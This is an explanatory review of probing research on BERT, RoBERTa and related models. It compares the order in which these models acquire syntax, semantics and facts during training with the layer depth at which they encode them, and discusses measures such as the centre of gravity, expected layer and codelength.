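# Do language models learn syntax, semantics and world knowledge in the same order as their layers encode them?

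## The two orders and what a match between them would mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from the text around them. It is trained only on text, without a separate grammar or encyclopedia, yet researchers can read parts of speech, sentence structure, the reference of pronouns and many facts from the numbers inside it. A model consists of stacked layers, and researchers have reported that in a trained model, simple grammatical properties are easiest to read in the lower layers and properties of meaning in the higher ones. They have also reported that models learn grammar early in training, and meaning and facts later. These two orders look alike, and the question is whether they are the same.

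Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) suggested in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* that the two orders match. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) had reported in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that the layer order in the model BERT runs from part-of-speech tags in the lower layers to coreference in the higher ones. The 2021 paper's claim was that "the same seems to apply during the training". The hedge is fair because the paper's own data came from successive training stages of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, so it compares training time in one model with layer depth in another. Neither group tested facts about the world, such as where a person was born.

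### Layers, checkpoints and probes

The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. At layer 0, the starting point, the word "bank" has the same vector whether it means a riverbank or a financial institution. Each later layer revises every token's vector by mixing in information from other positions, then passes the revised vectors to the next layer. BERT has 12 such layers in its base version and 24 in its large one. A layer can use only what the layers below it have produced, which is a reason to expect that what a layer encodes depends on its depth.

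Pretraining is the long phase in which the model learns from raw text, and it comes in two main kinds. Masked pretraining, the BERT kind, hides some tokens and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. In the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", an example from *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), a model predicting a hidden "Disney" can use "The important thing about" and everything from "is" to "brand". In next-token pretraining, the GPT kind, the model can use only the first four words to predict "Disney". *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats next-token pretraining as a special case of masked pretraining in which the whole right-hand side is masked. This affects what can later be read from the vectors, because in a GPT-style model the vector at "Disney" contains no information from the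 words that follow, in any layer.

Most of what researchers know about syntax in transformers comes from masked language models. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles and found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Only 13% of the studies compare masked with next-token models.

Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and a *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved along the way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, pretrained a RoBERTa model for one million steps and kept about 62 checkpoints, one every 20,000 steps and more at the very start. If a model learns two properties between the same two neighbouring checkpoints, the series can't show which it learned first. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, found that many properties were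 already close to their final level at step 20,000, the earliest trained checkpoint in a series of BERT models published by others, so they trained a denser early series of their own.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the vectors of a frozen model. If a probe trained to identify parts of speech can label the vector for "brand" as a noun in new sentences, then the vectors carry that information in a readable form, though this doesn't show that the model uses it. A *behavioural probe* involves no training and tests the model's own predictions. In Liu and colleagues' example, the last word of a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace is masked, and the test is whether the model fills in "Honolulu".

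Classifier probes are more useful than behavioural probes for comparing the two orders, because a classifier can be attached to any layer of any checkpoint and so can show both when a model learns something and at which layer it is encoded. Liu and colleagues tested facts and commonsense entirely with behavioural probes, which use only the model's output and so show when it learns something but not the layer. Finding the depth of those facts requires another method.

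### What counts as syntax, semantics and world knowledge

The Disney sentence contains most of the properties that people probe for. The labels "noun" for "brand" and "verb phrase" for "is a global brand" are examples of *local syntax*, because the word and its near neighbours are usually enough to determine them. Tenney, Xia and colleagues compared ELMo, an older two-layer recurrent model, with a simple network that had access to only two tokens on either side. The simple network achieved 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on parts of speech and on dependencies, the links between a word and the word it modifies or serves as subject.

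*Long-range syntax* connects words that are further apart. The first "is" agrees with "thing", across "about Disney", and a longer phrase between them would increase the distance. The distance is even greater in questions such as "What did she say that Disney is?", where the opening "what" belongs after the last word.

*Semantics* covers what the sentence expresses. "It" refers to Disney (coreference), and "The important thing about Disney" fills one of the verb's semantic roles. *World knowledge* is what a reader brings from outside the sentence, such as the fact that Disney has its headquarters in California.

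Any comparison should treat local and long-range syntax separately, because models do not learn them together. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, compared RoBERTa models trained on different amounts of text. On agreement, which is mostly local, nearly all the improvement came between 1 million and 10 million words. On questions like the one above, 90% of the possible improvement was spread out between 1 million and 100 million. Agreement is also far more common in text, as they point out, so distance may not be the whole reason. *Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) reports a sharper separation. Within the first 100 training steps, its models learned which verbs take an object. They learned the meaning-related classes of verbs after step 100, and relative clauses, where the dependency is not local, only after step 1,000. "Syntax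 before semantics" is therefore true there of which verbs take an object, but not of relative clauses. The paper warns that differences in frequency could produce this order too.

Semantics and world knowledge can be just as hard to tell apart by when a model learns them. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) tracked how Pythia-12b, a GPT-style model, learned constructions like "not to mention" across its training checkpoints. The model learned their form first. Its grasp of their meaning improved gradually, and so did its score on EWoK, a separate test of world knowledge.

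Researchers also draw the lines between syntax, semantics and world knowledge in different places. They disagree most about named entity labelling, such as identifying "Disney" as an organisation. Liu and colleagues class it as linguistic knowledge, alongside parts of speech, while Zhang and colleagues class it as semantic. Nikoulina and colleagues call it semantic when they discuss checkpoints, but a few pages earlier they group it with part-of-speech tagging as one of the "more local" tasks. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe persons and organisations as open-domain knowledge, which a model improves on as it encounters more names. All of these classifications are defensible, because a model can use the capital letter to identify "Disney" as a name and the phrase "global brand" to infer that it is a company, or it can rely on what it has already learned about the company without needing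 either clue.

Other tasks are also labelled inconsistently. Winograd-style pronoun puzzles require working out, for example, who "they" are in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy". Tenney, Xia and colleagues include them as a hard form of coreference, while Zhang and colleagues use them as their only commonsense task. The core semantic roles, roughly who did what to whom, follow syntax closely despite their name. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) observes that people in the field sometimes use "syntax" to mean knowledge of linguistic rules and "semantics" to mean use of language in the world, which puts facts under semantics. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that meaning permeates all language and that linguists dispute whether meaningless structures exist at all. A claim about the order of syntax and semantics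 is therefore of little use unless it is clear which tasks each term covers.

### Turning time and depth into numbers

*Acquisition order* is the order in which properties reach a fixed share of their best probing score during pretraining. The measure comes from Liu and colleagues, who define *learning progress* as the number of updates a model needs to reach x% of its best score across all checkpoints, where x is 90, 95 or 97. If the best score for dependencies is 90 points, 90% learning progress is the number of updates at the first checkpoint that scores at least 81 points.

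The choice of x can change the order. Suppose that one property reaches 90% of its best score at step 10,000 but 97% only at step 300,000, while a second reaches those levels at steps 40,000 and 80,000. The first property is then acquired earlier at the 90% threshold but later at the 97% threshold. The measure also assigns an acquisition step to things that a model never learns. In one of Liu and colleagues' reasoning tests, the model has to choose whether a chicken "never", "sometimes" or "always" has horns. RoBERTa's best score on that test came before any training, so the formula would report acquisition at step zero.

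*Layer order* is the order of properties by the depth at which a given model encodes them most readably. The usual measure is Tenney, Das and Pavlick's *centre of gravity*. Their probe does not read a single layer. It reads a weighted mixture of all of them, from layer 0 to the top layer L, and it learns the weights together with the task. A softmax function keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one. Writing $s^{(\ell)}$ for the weight on layer $\ell$,

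$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \cdot s^{(\ell)}$$

For a toy model with four layers above the embeddings, let the weights on layers 0 to 4 be 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.0, which is the layer where the weights peak. But five equal weights of 0.2 also give 2.0, and so do weights of one half on layer 0 and one half on layer 4. A centre of gravity in the middle of a model can therefore mean that the information is concentrated there, spread evenly across the layers, or split between the two ends. This matters in practice because Tenney and colleagues found close to uniform weights for some of their semantic tasks.

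The mixing probe is convenient because training it at a checkpoint produces both a score, used for the acquisition order, and a set of weights, used for the layer order. Repeating this at every checkpoint tracks each property across both training time and layer depth.

### The weak and the strong form

The claim that the two orders match can mean two things. The weak form, *rank match*, holds when properties the model learns earlier are encoded in lower layers of the final model. Testing it requires knowing when the model learned each property and how deep that property is in the final model. The strong form, *growth in place*, holds when each property first appears at the depth where it ends up, and the network develops from the bottom layers upwards. Testing it requires knowing the depth of every property at every checkpoint.

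Growth in place implies rank match, but a model can also reach rank match without it. For example, a model might acquire parts of speech at step 10,000, dependencies at 40,000 and coreference at 100,000, with all three at first most readable around layer 6. Over the next several hundred thousand updates, parts of speech might move down to layer 3 and coreference up to layer 9. The order of the final layers would then match the order of acquisition perfectly, although only dependencies, which stayed at layer 6, grew in place. Something similar happens in BERT, where Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that tasks share layers for much of training and that the pipeline "emerges quite late".

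The best argument for expecting even the weak form starts from the standard view, which Zhang and colleagues recall, that a sentence's meaning is computed from its syntactic structure. If a transformer works in a similar way, the layers that compute meaning must lie above those that compute structure, and the model cannot learn much about meaning until it has learned structure. This dependence would then produce both orders. Another possible explanation is that easy labels are quick to learn and need few layers. The argument from dependence barely applies to facts. A model learns where Disney has its headquarters from text that mentions it, which may be rare, so it can learn this late in training without needing a high layer.

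*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) probed nine levels of linguistic structure across layers and training checkpoints. It found a hierarchy, but most of it seems to be explained by the length of the stretch of sound each level covers. Information about the form, meaning and grammar of words peaks in the same layers, and the models sometimes learn a word's meaning before its form. This gives some reason for caution, because properties encoded at the same depth have no layer order that an acquisition order could match.

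### An invented example

Kendall's tau is a standard way to compare two rankings. A pair of properties is concordant if both rankings put them in the same order, and discordant if the rankings put them in opposite orders. Without ties, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

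The figures below are made up for illustration.

| Property | Acquired at step | Layer in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 10,000 | 3 |
| Dependencies | 40,000 | 6 |
| Named entities | 60,000 | 5 |
| Facts | 500,000 | 4 |

Four properties make six pairs. The model learns parts of speech first and encodes them lowest, so their three pairs are all concordant. It learns dependencies before entities but encodes them higher, which makes that pair discordant. It learns facts last but encodes them below both dependencies and entities, which adds two more discordant pairs. With three pairs on each side, tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0, meaning the two orders have no overall correlation.

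If we leave out the facts, as a study confined to linguistic properties would, three pairs remain. Two are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The same model now has a weak rank match only because the list of properties changed. A tau of 1/3 is also weak evidence, because three properties can be ordered in six ways and half of those give a tau of 1/3 or higher. Even a perfect score would occur by chance one time in six, compared with one in 24 for four properties.

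The depth at which facts are encoded matters as much as whether they are included. If they move from layer 4 to layer 7 in the table, only the pair of dependencies and entities remains discordant, and tau rises from 0 to 2/3. Researchers disagree about that depth in real models. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* contrasts one claim that factual information lies in the upper layers with another that it lies in the middle layers.

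## The layer order found in BERT and how firm it is

Most claims about the layer order of syntax and semantics trace back to a 2019 study of BERT by Tenney and colleagues. They placed part-of-speech tags in the lowest layers, followed by parsing, named entities, semantic roles and then coreference. Older language software worked in much the same order, with a separate program for each step, and this is the "classical NLP pipeline" of the paper's title. Later studies mostly agree that coreference is encoded in the higher layers, but they agree much less about the rest, because the order changes with the measure, the model and the length of the phrases in the test data.

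### Edge probing

Tagging, parsing and coreference usually have separate programs and scores, which makes them hard to compare across layers. *Edge probing* gives them all the same format, in which a probe receives the model's vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, called spans, and predicts a label. In "Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board", the entity probe receives the vectors for "Pierre Vinken" and should predict "person". The semantic role probe receives the vectors for "join" and "Pierre Vinken" and should predict the label for the one who acts. The coreference probe predicts yes or no, for example whether "you" and "Tony" are the same person in "Thank you very much, Tony".

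The probe has no access to anything outside the spans, so if it gets "you" and "Tony" right, BERT must already have moved the relevant context into those two vectors.

Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks, three of which cover syntax: part-of-speech tagging, constituents (labelling phrases, such as "verb phrase") and dependencies. The other five are named entities, semantic roles, coreference, semantic proto-roles and relation classification. Proto-roles break a role down into properties, such as whether the participant acts knowingly. Relation classification identifies the link between two things in a sentence. If someone sends names into space, for example, "space" is the destination of "names".

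### Two ways of measuring depth

A probe trained on a weighted mixture of all the layers gives the centre of gravity. Tenney and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights are, by their divergence from a uniform distribution. With L layers above the embeddings and weights $s^{(\ell)}$, this is

$$K(s) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} \log\left[(L+1)\, s^{(\ell)}\right]$$

K is zero when every layer has the same weight and largest when one layer has all the weight. When K is low, a centre of gravity near the midpoint, layer 12 in the 24-layer BERT, may not mark a real peak.

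The *expected layer* comes from *cumulative scoring*. Here the researchers train a series of probes. The probe $P^{(0)}$ can use only layer 0, $P^{(1)}$ can use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the improvement in score when that layer becomes available:

$$\Delta^{(\ell)} = \text{Score}(P^{(\ell)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(\ell-1)})$$

The expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

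$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \cdot \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

In an invented model with four layers, a probe scores 80 on layer 0 alone, then 90, 95, 96 and 96 as layers 1 to 4 are added one at a time. The gains are 10, 5, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0)/16, or about 1.4. The calculation leaves out the starting score of 80, so the expected layer shows only where the score improves on what the probe achieved from the word's own vector, before any context.

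A property can therefore have a low expected layer and still be easiest to decode at a higher one. Suppose probes trained on one layer at a time in the same model score 80, 90, 95, 96 and 90 on layers 0 to 4. Layer 3 is the best single layer, although most of the gain comes at layers 1 and 2. Several disagreements about BERT result from the difference between these two measures.

The expected layer and the centre of gravity can also rank tasks differently. A semantic task with nearly flat weights could have a lower centre of gravity than dependencies but a higher expected layer, if its largest gains come from the upper layers. The expected layer is the better measure for such tasks.

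### Single sentences can go out of order

Both measures average over thousands of examples. To see what happens in one sentence, Tenney and colleagues followed the probes' predictions from layer to layer. One example begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat" and "toronto" is a team. By layers 2 to 3, the probes had settled on the semantic role of "toronto" as the one acted upon. Their label for its entity type changed from place to organisation over layers 3 to 7. A strict pipeline would have identified the entity before assigning the role.

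Another example begins "china today blacked out a cnn interview". The word "today" looks like a date until the rest of the sentence shows that "china today" is an organisation. The part-of-speech label changed from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changed from date to organisation in layers 4 to 5. The role of the one acting appeared in the probes' predictions only from layer 6. The role came last, but the part-of-speech label, supposedly the lowest step, was still changing while the entity label changed.

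Tenney and colleagues conclude that BERT can revise low-level decisions using higher-level information, and they write in the abstract that it often does. Their two example sentences can't show how often this happens, but they show that individual words don't always follow the layer order. That order is an average, so it could hold even if many words didn't follow it.

### Is part-of-speech tagging really at the bottom?

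The lowest place in the order is less secure than it looks. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), which scored each layer separately, found that part-of-speech tagging and chunking, which splits a sentence into short phrases, worked best at the middle layers in both sizes of BERT. *A Primer in BERTology* points out this conflicting result. Scores for relations between pairs of words rise and fall in a similar way. In the 24-layer BERT, six of the seven scores are higher at layer 16 than at layer 8, and lower again at layer 23.

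Much of this conflict disappears when the measures are considered separately. Part-of-speech tagging gains most from the first few layers, so its expected layer is low. But the middle layers still add a little, so the best single layer can be well above those first few. Calling part of speech "low" therefore describes where BERT works out most tags better than it describes where they are easiest to read.

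The best close study of tagging is on Dutch. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim, 2020) probed BERTje, a BERT model trained on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. It covered four tasks on six datasets: tagging, dependencies, named entities and coreference. Both models showed roughly the same pipeline as English BERT. The weights for tagging and dependencies also followed nearly the same curves on two datasets from different genres, which suggests that they depend more on the task than on the particular sentences.

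The tagging weights peaked in layers 5 to 9 of 12, though, so tagging was not confined to the bottom in these models either. Different kinds of words also behaved differently:

| Word class | Tagging score across the layers |
|---|---|
| Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns | Rises over the first six layers, then stays level |
| Nouns and proper nouns | Rises quickly, then stays fairly stable |
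| Verbs | Keeps improving for more layers than nouns |
| Adjectives and adverbs | Falls in the later layers |

The probes' mistakes also changed with depth. Probes on the lower half of the models more often mistook verbs for determiners, while probes on the upper half more often mistook nouns for adjectives. A single number for the depth of "part of speech" averages over these differences. De Vries and colleagues accept the order in outline but dispute how sharp it is.

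In their results, all 26 probes (one for each of 13 layers in each model), including those on layer 0, gave the correct tag for the same 85% of the Dutch test words. Any difference between layers in the tagging scores therefore comes from the remaining 1,720 words. There is even less room for layers to differ on named entities, where the accuracy of the cumulative probes ranged from 0.979 to 0.991. The depth of entities in these models thus depends on a difference of 1.2 percentage points. For coreference the range was about eight times as wide, from 0.630 to 0.729, which is one reason to trust the position of coreference more than that of entities.

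De Vries and colleagues found that the mixing weights for multilingual BERT always peaked in an earlier layer than those for BERTje on the same task. They suggest that a model with a large vocabulary shared by many languages may have to start turning its vectors back into particular word pieces sooner. So layer 6 in one model is not equivalent to layer 6 in another, even when both have 12 layers. It is safer to compare models by the order of tasks within each one than by layer numbers.

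### What changes when the measure is codelength

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, go further and reject mixing weights as a way to compare layers. A layer's contribution to the mixture depends on both its weight and the length of its vectors. If the vectors at layer 0 are a tenth as long as those at layer 5, layer 0 needs ten times the weight to contribute equally, so a large weight may only make up for short vectors.

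This is a severe problem for XLNet, a relative of BERT that predicts words in a shuffled order. Its layer-0 vectors are far shorter than the others, and an earlier study had concluded from the weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that this conclusion may be wrong. In BERT, the vector lengths are about the same across layers, so the objection is much weaker, though they warn that even small differences could matter. The objection also doesn't apply to the expected layer, which is calculated from scores, not weights.

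Their replacement is *codelength*, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels together with the probe. They train a separate probe on each layer and report compression, the length of the naive code divided by the codelength. For N labels drawn from K classes,

$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{codelength}}$$

The dependency task has 49 labels, so sending one without using the model takes log₂ 49, or about 5.6 bits. With the vectors from BERT's layer 0, compression is 5.99, which reduces this to about 0.94 bits per label. With layer 8, compression is 15.25 and each label takes about 0.37 bits. Higher compression means that the probe needs fewer examples, makes fewer errors, or both.

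Fayyaz and colleagues applied this to the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. Unlike BERT, ELECTRA is trained to detect which words in a sentence a second model has replaced. The table uses their scores for every layer to give the layer where each task peaks, followed in brackets by the lowest layer that reaches 90% of the best compression. The 90% layer is the depth equivalent of the threshold used for learning progress.

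| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic roles | 7 (5) | 4 (3) | 7 (5) |
| Dependencies | 8 (6) | 6 (3) | 8 (7) |
| Named entities | 9 (5) | 4 (3) | 6 (4) |
| Coreference | 9 (7) | 9 (3) | 10 (9) |

Coreference never peaks below any of the other tasks, which fits the order from 2019. Dependencies fit it less well. Although they are a syntactic task, they peak above semantic roles in all three models, and in BERT and ELECTRA they also reach the 90% mark later than both roles and entities.

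The gaps are so small that any fixed order of these three tasks is doubtful. In BERT, the compression for semantic roles is 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8, so the location of the peak depends on a difference of less than half a percent. In XLNet, the compression for coreference barely peaks at layer 9, staying between 3.88 and 3.97 from layer 4 to layer 9, and at the 90% threshold all four tasks tie at layer 3.

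Fayyaz and colleagues summarise each task's depth by a centre of gravity computed from compression instead of mixing weights. For BERT, their layer scores give about 6.3 for semantic roles and 6.5 for the other three tasks. These values are close because every layer has some compression, which pulls all the averages towards layer 6, the midpoint. The measure works better for comparing models. For dependencies, it gives about 6.1 in XLNet, 6.5 in BERT and 6.7 in ELECTRA, consistent with their main finding that XLNet concentrates linguistic information in earlier layers and ELECTRA in later ones.

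They suspect that the training task is responsible. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict particular words from their top layer, and some linguistic information may fade as the vectors turn back into word identities. ELECTRA is trained to detect whether a word fits its context, which may favor keeping that information. The three models also differ in other ways, so this remains a hypothesis. The difference matters whatever its cause, because most research on syntax in transformers has used BERT and its variants, and the depths at which BERT encodes linguistic information don't hold even for its close relatives.

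### Distance between words

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the expected-layer results in the 12-layer BERT but rejected the usual interpretation. Tasks differ in kind, but also in how much of the sentence a probe's answer spans. Most entity names are a few words long, while two mentions of the same person can be far apart. If longer distances need more layers, coreference could have a high expected layer because of distance and not because it is semantic.

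To test this, they defined *context length* as the span's length in single-span tasks and as the distance covered by both spans in two-span tasks. They then grouped the test examples into narrow ranges of context length, such as 3 to 5 tokens, and computed the expected layer for each range. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer context lengths.

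Differences in example length can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected layer for dependencies is 3 on short examples and 5 on long ones, while for entities it is 4 on short examples and 6 on long ones. Dependencies are lower at both lengths. But if 90% of the dependency examples are long and 90% of the entity examples are short, dependencies average 4.8 and entities 4.2, so dependencies appear higher. Slobodkin and colleagues found this reversal in BERT for these same two tasks. Dependencies had the lower expected layer within every range of lengths, but a suitable choice of examples put them above entities.

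They could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks by choosing the mix of lengths for each task. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of the possible rankings never appeared, even though they chose the test data to produce as many as possible. The gap between semantic roles and coreference could shrink to almost nothing, while proto-roles and relation classification could swap order.

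Their results also indicate how close some tasks were before lengths were controlled. When they matched the length distributions of two tasks, one gap shrank by 86%, or 0.73 of a layer, so it must have been about 0.85 of a layer before. Another gap changed by 1.24 layers and became more than 50 times as large, so those two tasks had started only about 0.02 of a layer apart, which is too small a gap to base a ranking on.

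The paper is therefore a strong objection to explaining the order by task type alone, but a weaker objection to the order itself. Controlling for length even strengthens the evidence for the classical account in some cases. Dependencies are still encoded in lower layers than entities at every length, and constituents in lower layers than semantic roles.

Distance may also explain an order within syntax. *Derivational Probing* (2025) computed expected layers for parts of a sentence's structure in both sizes of BERT. Subjects, objects and prepositional phrases tended to have lower expected layers than the structure of the whole sentence, which had the highest in every comparison. The paper interprets this as BERT building small pieces first and gradually joining them. But the whole sentence also spans more words than any of its parts, so a difference in context length would predict the same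 result. Under either explanation, BERT encodes local syntax in lower layers than long-range syntax, so syntax as a whole has no single depth.

*A Primer in BERTology* collects some older findings that are consistent with this. Knowledge of linear word order declines around layer 4 of the 12-layer BERT. Subject-verb agreement, one kind of syntax, is best at around layers 8 to 9, about as high as the compression peaks for entities and coreference.

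*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports results that are harder to reconcile with the classical order. It identified which attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, each task needs, and computed centres of gravity from their layers. With an ordinary classifier, constituents, semantic roles and coreference all had lower centres of gravity than part of speech. With a method that presents the task to the model as a prompt, semantic roles were lowest and part of speech was highest, nearly the reverse of the classical order. Finding the heads a task needs is different from finding the layer where its labels are readable, so these results don't directly overturn the BERT ones. But they show that the order depends on the method even when the formula for the centre of gravity stays the same.

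### The part of the order that holds

Part of speech, dependencies, named entities, semantic roles and coreference are enough to show how much of the pipeline can be compared with acquisition order. These five properties form ten pairs.

- **Coreference at or above the other four.** This has the best support. It holds for expected layers in BERT and, among the tasks that Fayyaz and colleagues tested, for the peaks in all three models. The lead over entities disappears at BERT's own peak, and XLNet's scores are almost too flat to count.
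- **Part of speech below dependencies, entities and semantic roles.** These three pairs hold for the depth at which BERT gains most of the information. They are unreliable for the depth at which a single layer is most readable, because tagging then moves up to the middle.
- **Dependencies, entities and semantic roles among themselves.** These three pairs are best treated as ties. Expected layers favour dependencies below entities, but compression puts dependencies above semantic roles, by a margin of about one layer.

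So it is fairly safe to say that local syntax sits below coreference in BERT, but not safe to say that every syntactic task sits below every semantic one. Because the safer claim is looser, acquisition order can more easily match it by chance, and a match is weaker evidence. If a model acquired the five properties in a random order, coreference would come last one time in five, and part of speech would come first with coreference last one time in 20.

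## RoBERTa: linguistic knowledge early, facts and commonsense later

Studies of finished models can show only the layer order. Much of the early evidence on the acquisition order comes from a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who retrained RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters) and ran the same tests on about 62 checkpoints. The model learned grammar quickly, learned facts and commonsense more slowly, and never learned much of the reasoning they tested.

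Their training text was 205 GB (about 46 billion tokens) of books, Wikipedia, news, web pages and stories. One pass took 360,851 updates, so the full run of 1 million updates covered the text a little less than three times.

### The five packages of tests

The tests came from five published packages. In the examples below, italics mark the word that the model or classifier has to get right.

| Package | Knowledge | Example | Task |
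|---|---|---|---|
| LKT | Linguistic | "I'm staying away from the *stock*" (a noun) | A trained classifier labels the word |
| BLiMP | Linguistic | "These casseroles *disgust* Kayla", not "disgusts" | The model scores the correct sentence higher |
| LAMA | Factual and commonsense | "A Turing machine handles *symbols* on a strip of tape" | The model ranks the hidden word first in its whole vocabulary |
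| CAT | Commonsense | "Money can be used for buying *cars*", not "stars" | The model scores the sensible sentence higher |
| oLMpics | Reasoning | "It was *not* hot, it was really cold", not "really" | The model picks the hidden word from two to five options |

LKT takes its name and tasks from *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. The tasks include parts of speech, chunking, named entities and the dependency links between words. Only this package trains a classifier. The classifier is linear because Liu and colleagues found in a pilot that more powerful ones scored well even on an untrained RoBERTa, so they couldn't be used to track what the model was learning.

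*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) tests grammar with pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible. Templates were used to generate 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, which cover 12 grammatical phenomena. To score a sentence, Liu and colleagues hid each word in turn and averaged the log probabilities that RoBERTa gave to the hidden words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) objects that the templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences are implausible, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but point out that both sentences in a pair are equally implausible, so a difference in score still reflects the grammar.

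*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, which has four parts. Google-RE covers where and when people were born and where they died. T-REx covers 41 relations from the database Wikidata, such as which country a city is the capital of. ConceptNet covers commonsense, for example that ravens can fly. SQuAD consists of 305 questions that the researchers reworded as statements with the last word missing, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" becomes "The theory of relativity was developed by ____."

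Each relation in Google-RE and T-REx has one wording, and every answer is a single word. Because another wording might produce the right answer, Petroni and colleagues treat the scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge. RoBERTa may therefore learn a fact some time before LAMA detects it. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) adds that several words can be right for the same blank. For "Birds have", the answer in LAMA is "feathers", but BERT-large ranked "wings" higher, which is just as true.

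### When the model learned each kind of knowledge

Liu and colleagues report that 97% of the improvement on LKT came within the first 20% of updates, when RoBERTa had read a little over half of its corpus. On BLiMP, RoBERTa took longer, reaching 97% of its best average score after 36% of training, or almost exactly one pass through the corpus. On most of the LAMA and CAT tests, it needed more than half of training to reach the same threshold.

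On oLMpics, RoBERTa never did better than chance at comparing the sizes of objects. It improved somewhat at naming the category that two things share, such as a ferry and a floatplane, and slightly at working out which of three people is the oldest. Its score on the "not hot" type of sentence rose quickly, fell for the rest of the first half of training and began to rise again towards the end, so an acquisition step is not very meaningful for that task.

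Liu and colleagues describe the LKT result as a share of the *improvement*, but they define learning progress as a share of the *best score*, which is a higher percentage when a score starts high. If a tagging probe scores 80 on the untrained model and 96 at its best, it reaches 97% of its best score at about 93, after 82% of the possible improvement. Part of the head start for linguistic knowledge could come from high starting scores.

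For slow tests, the problem is that the acquisition step depends on the length of the run. If a score is still rising when training stops, a longer run would produce a higher best score and therefore a later acquisition step. "More than half of training" applies only to this run of 1 million updates, and the same model might meet the threshold at a different step in a run of 2 million.

### The spread within each kind

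RoBERTa learned the LKT tasks at similar speeds, but its speed varied more across BLiMP. It reached the 97% threshold about as quickly as on LKT, or faster, for irregular verb forms, subject-verb agreement, and agreement between words like "that" and their nouns. It was slower on filler-gaps and islands, the other two of the five phenomena that Liu and colleagues discuss in detail.

In a filler-gap dependency, a word appears away from its usual place, like "what" in "Brett knew what many waiters find". Islands are parts of a sentence that a word can't move out of. English allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?", where "which" has moved without its noun.

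Islands are hard even for fully trained models. Warstadt and colleagues found that GPT-2 scored 70.6% on them, its lowest score on any phenomenon, and 89.0% on subject-verb agreement. The BLiMP tests that RoBERTa learns slowly therefore include long-range syntax. Other studies also find that models learn long-range syntax later than local syntax.

Progress also varied across the factual tests. Scores on SQuAD and ConceptNet rose slowly but steadily, scores on T-REx levelled off quickly, and the model had trouble learning Google-RE at all. Among the CAT tests, scores on Winograd-style puzzles and on a test of arguments fluctuated or even fell.

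Guessing may explain some of the difference between T-REx and Google-RE. Petroni and colleagues calculated that a model that always gave the same answer for each relation could score up to 22.0% on T-REx, where BERT-base scored 31.1%. On Google-RE this strategy could score at most 4.4%, while BERT-base scored 9.8% overall and 1.5% on birth dates. A model could learn early that "The official language of" a country is often "English", do fairly well on T-REx, and improve little afterwards. It can't guess people's birth years this way.

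Because of these differences, the order of the groups holds only on average. RoBERTa may well learn some facts before some grammar, so a comparison with layer depth would ideally use the individual tests.

### Could the type of test produce the order?

Liu and colleagues tested linguistic and factual knowledge in different ways. LKT, which tests linguistic knowledge, trains a classifier on labelled examples, and the classifier can partly make up for weaknesses in the model's vectors. LAMA, which tests factual knowledge, has no such classifier. This difference alone could make linguistic knowledge seem to be learned earlier.

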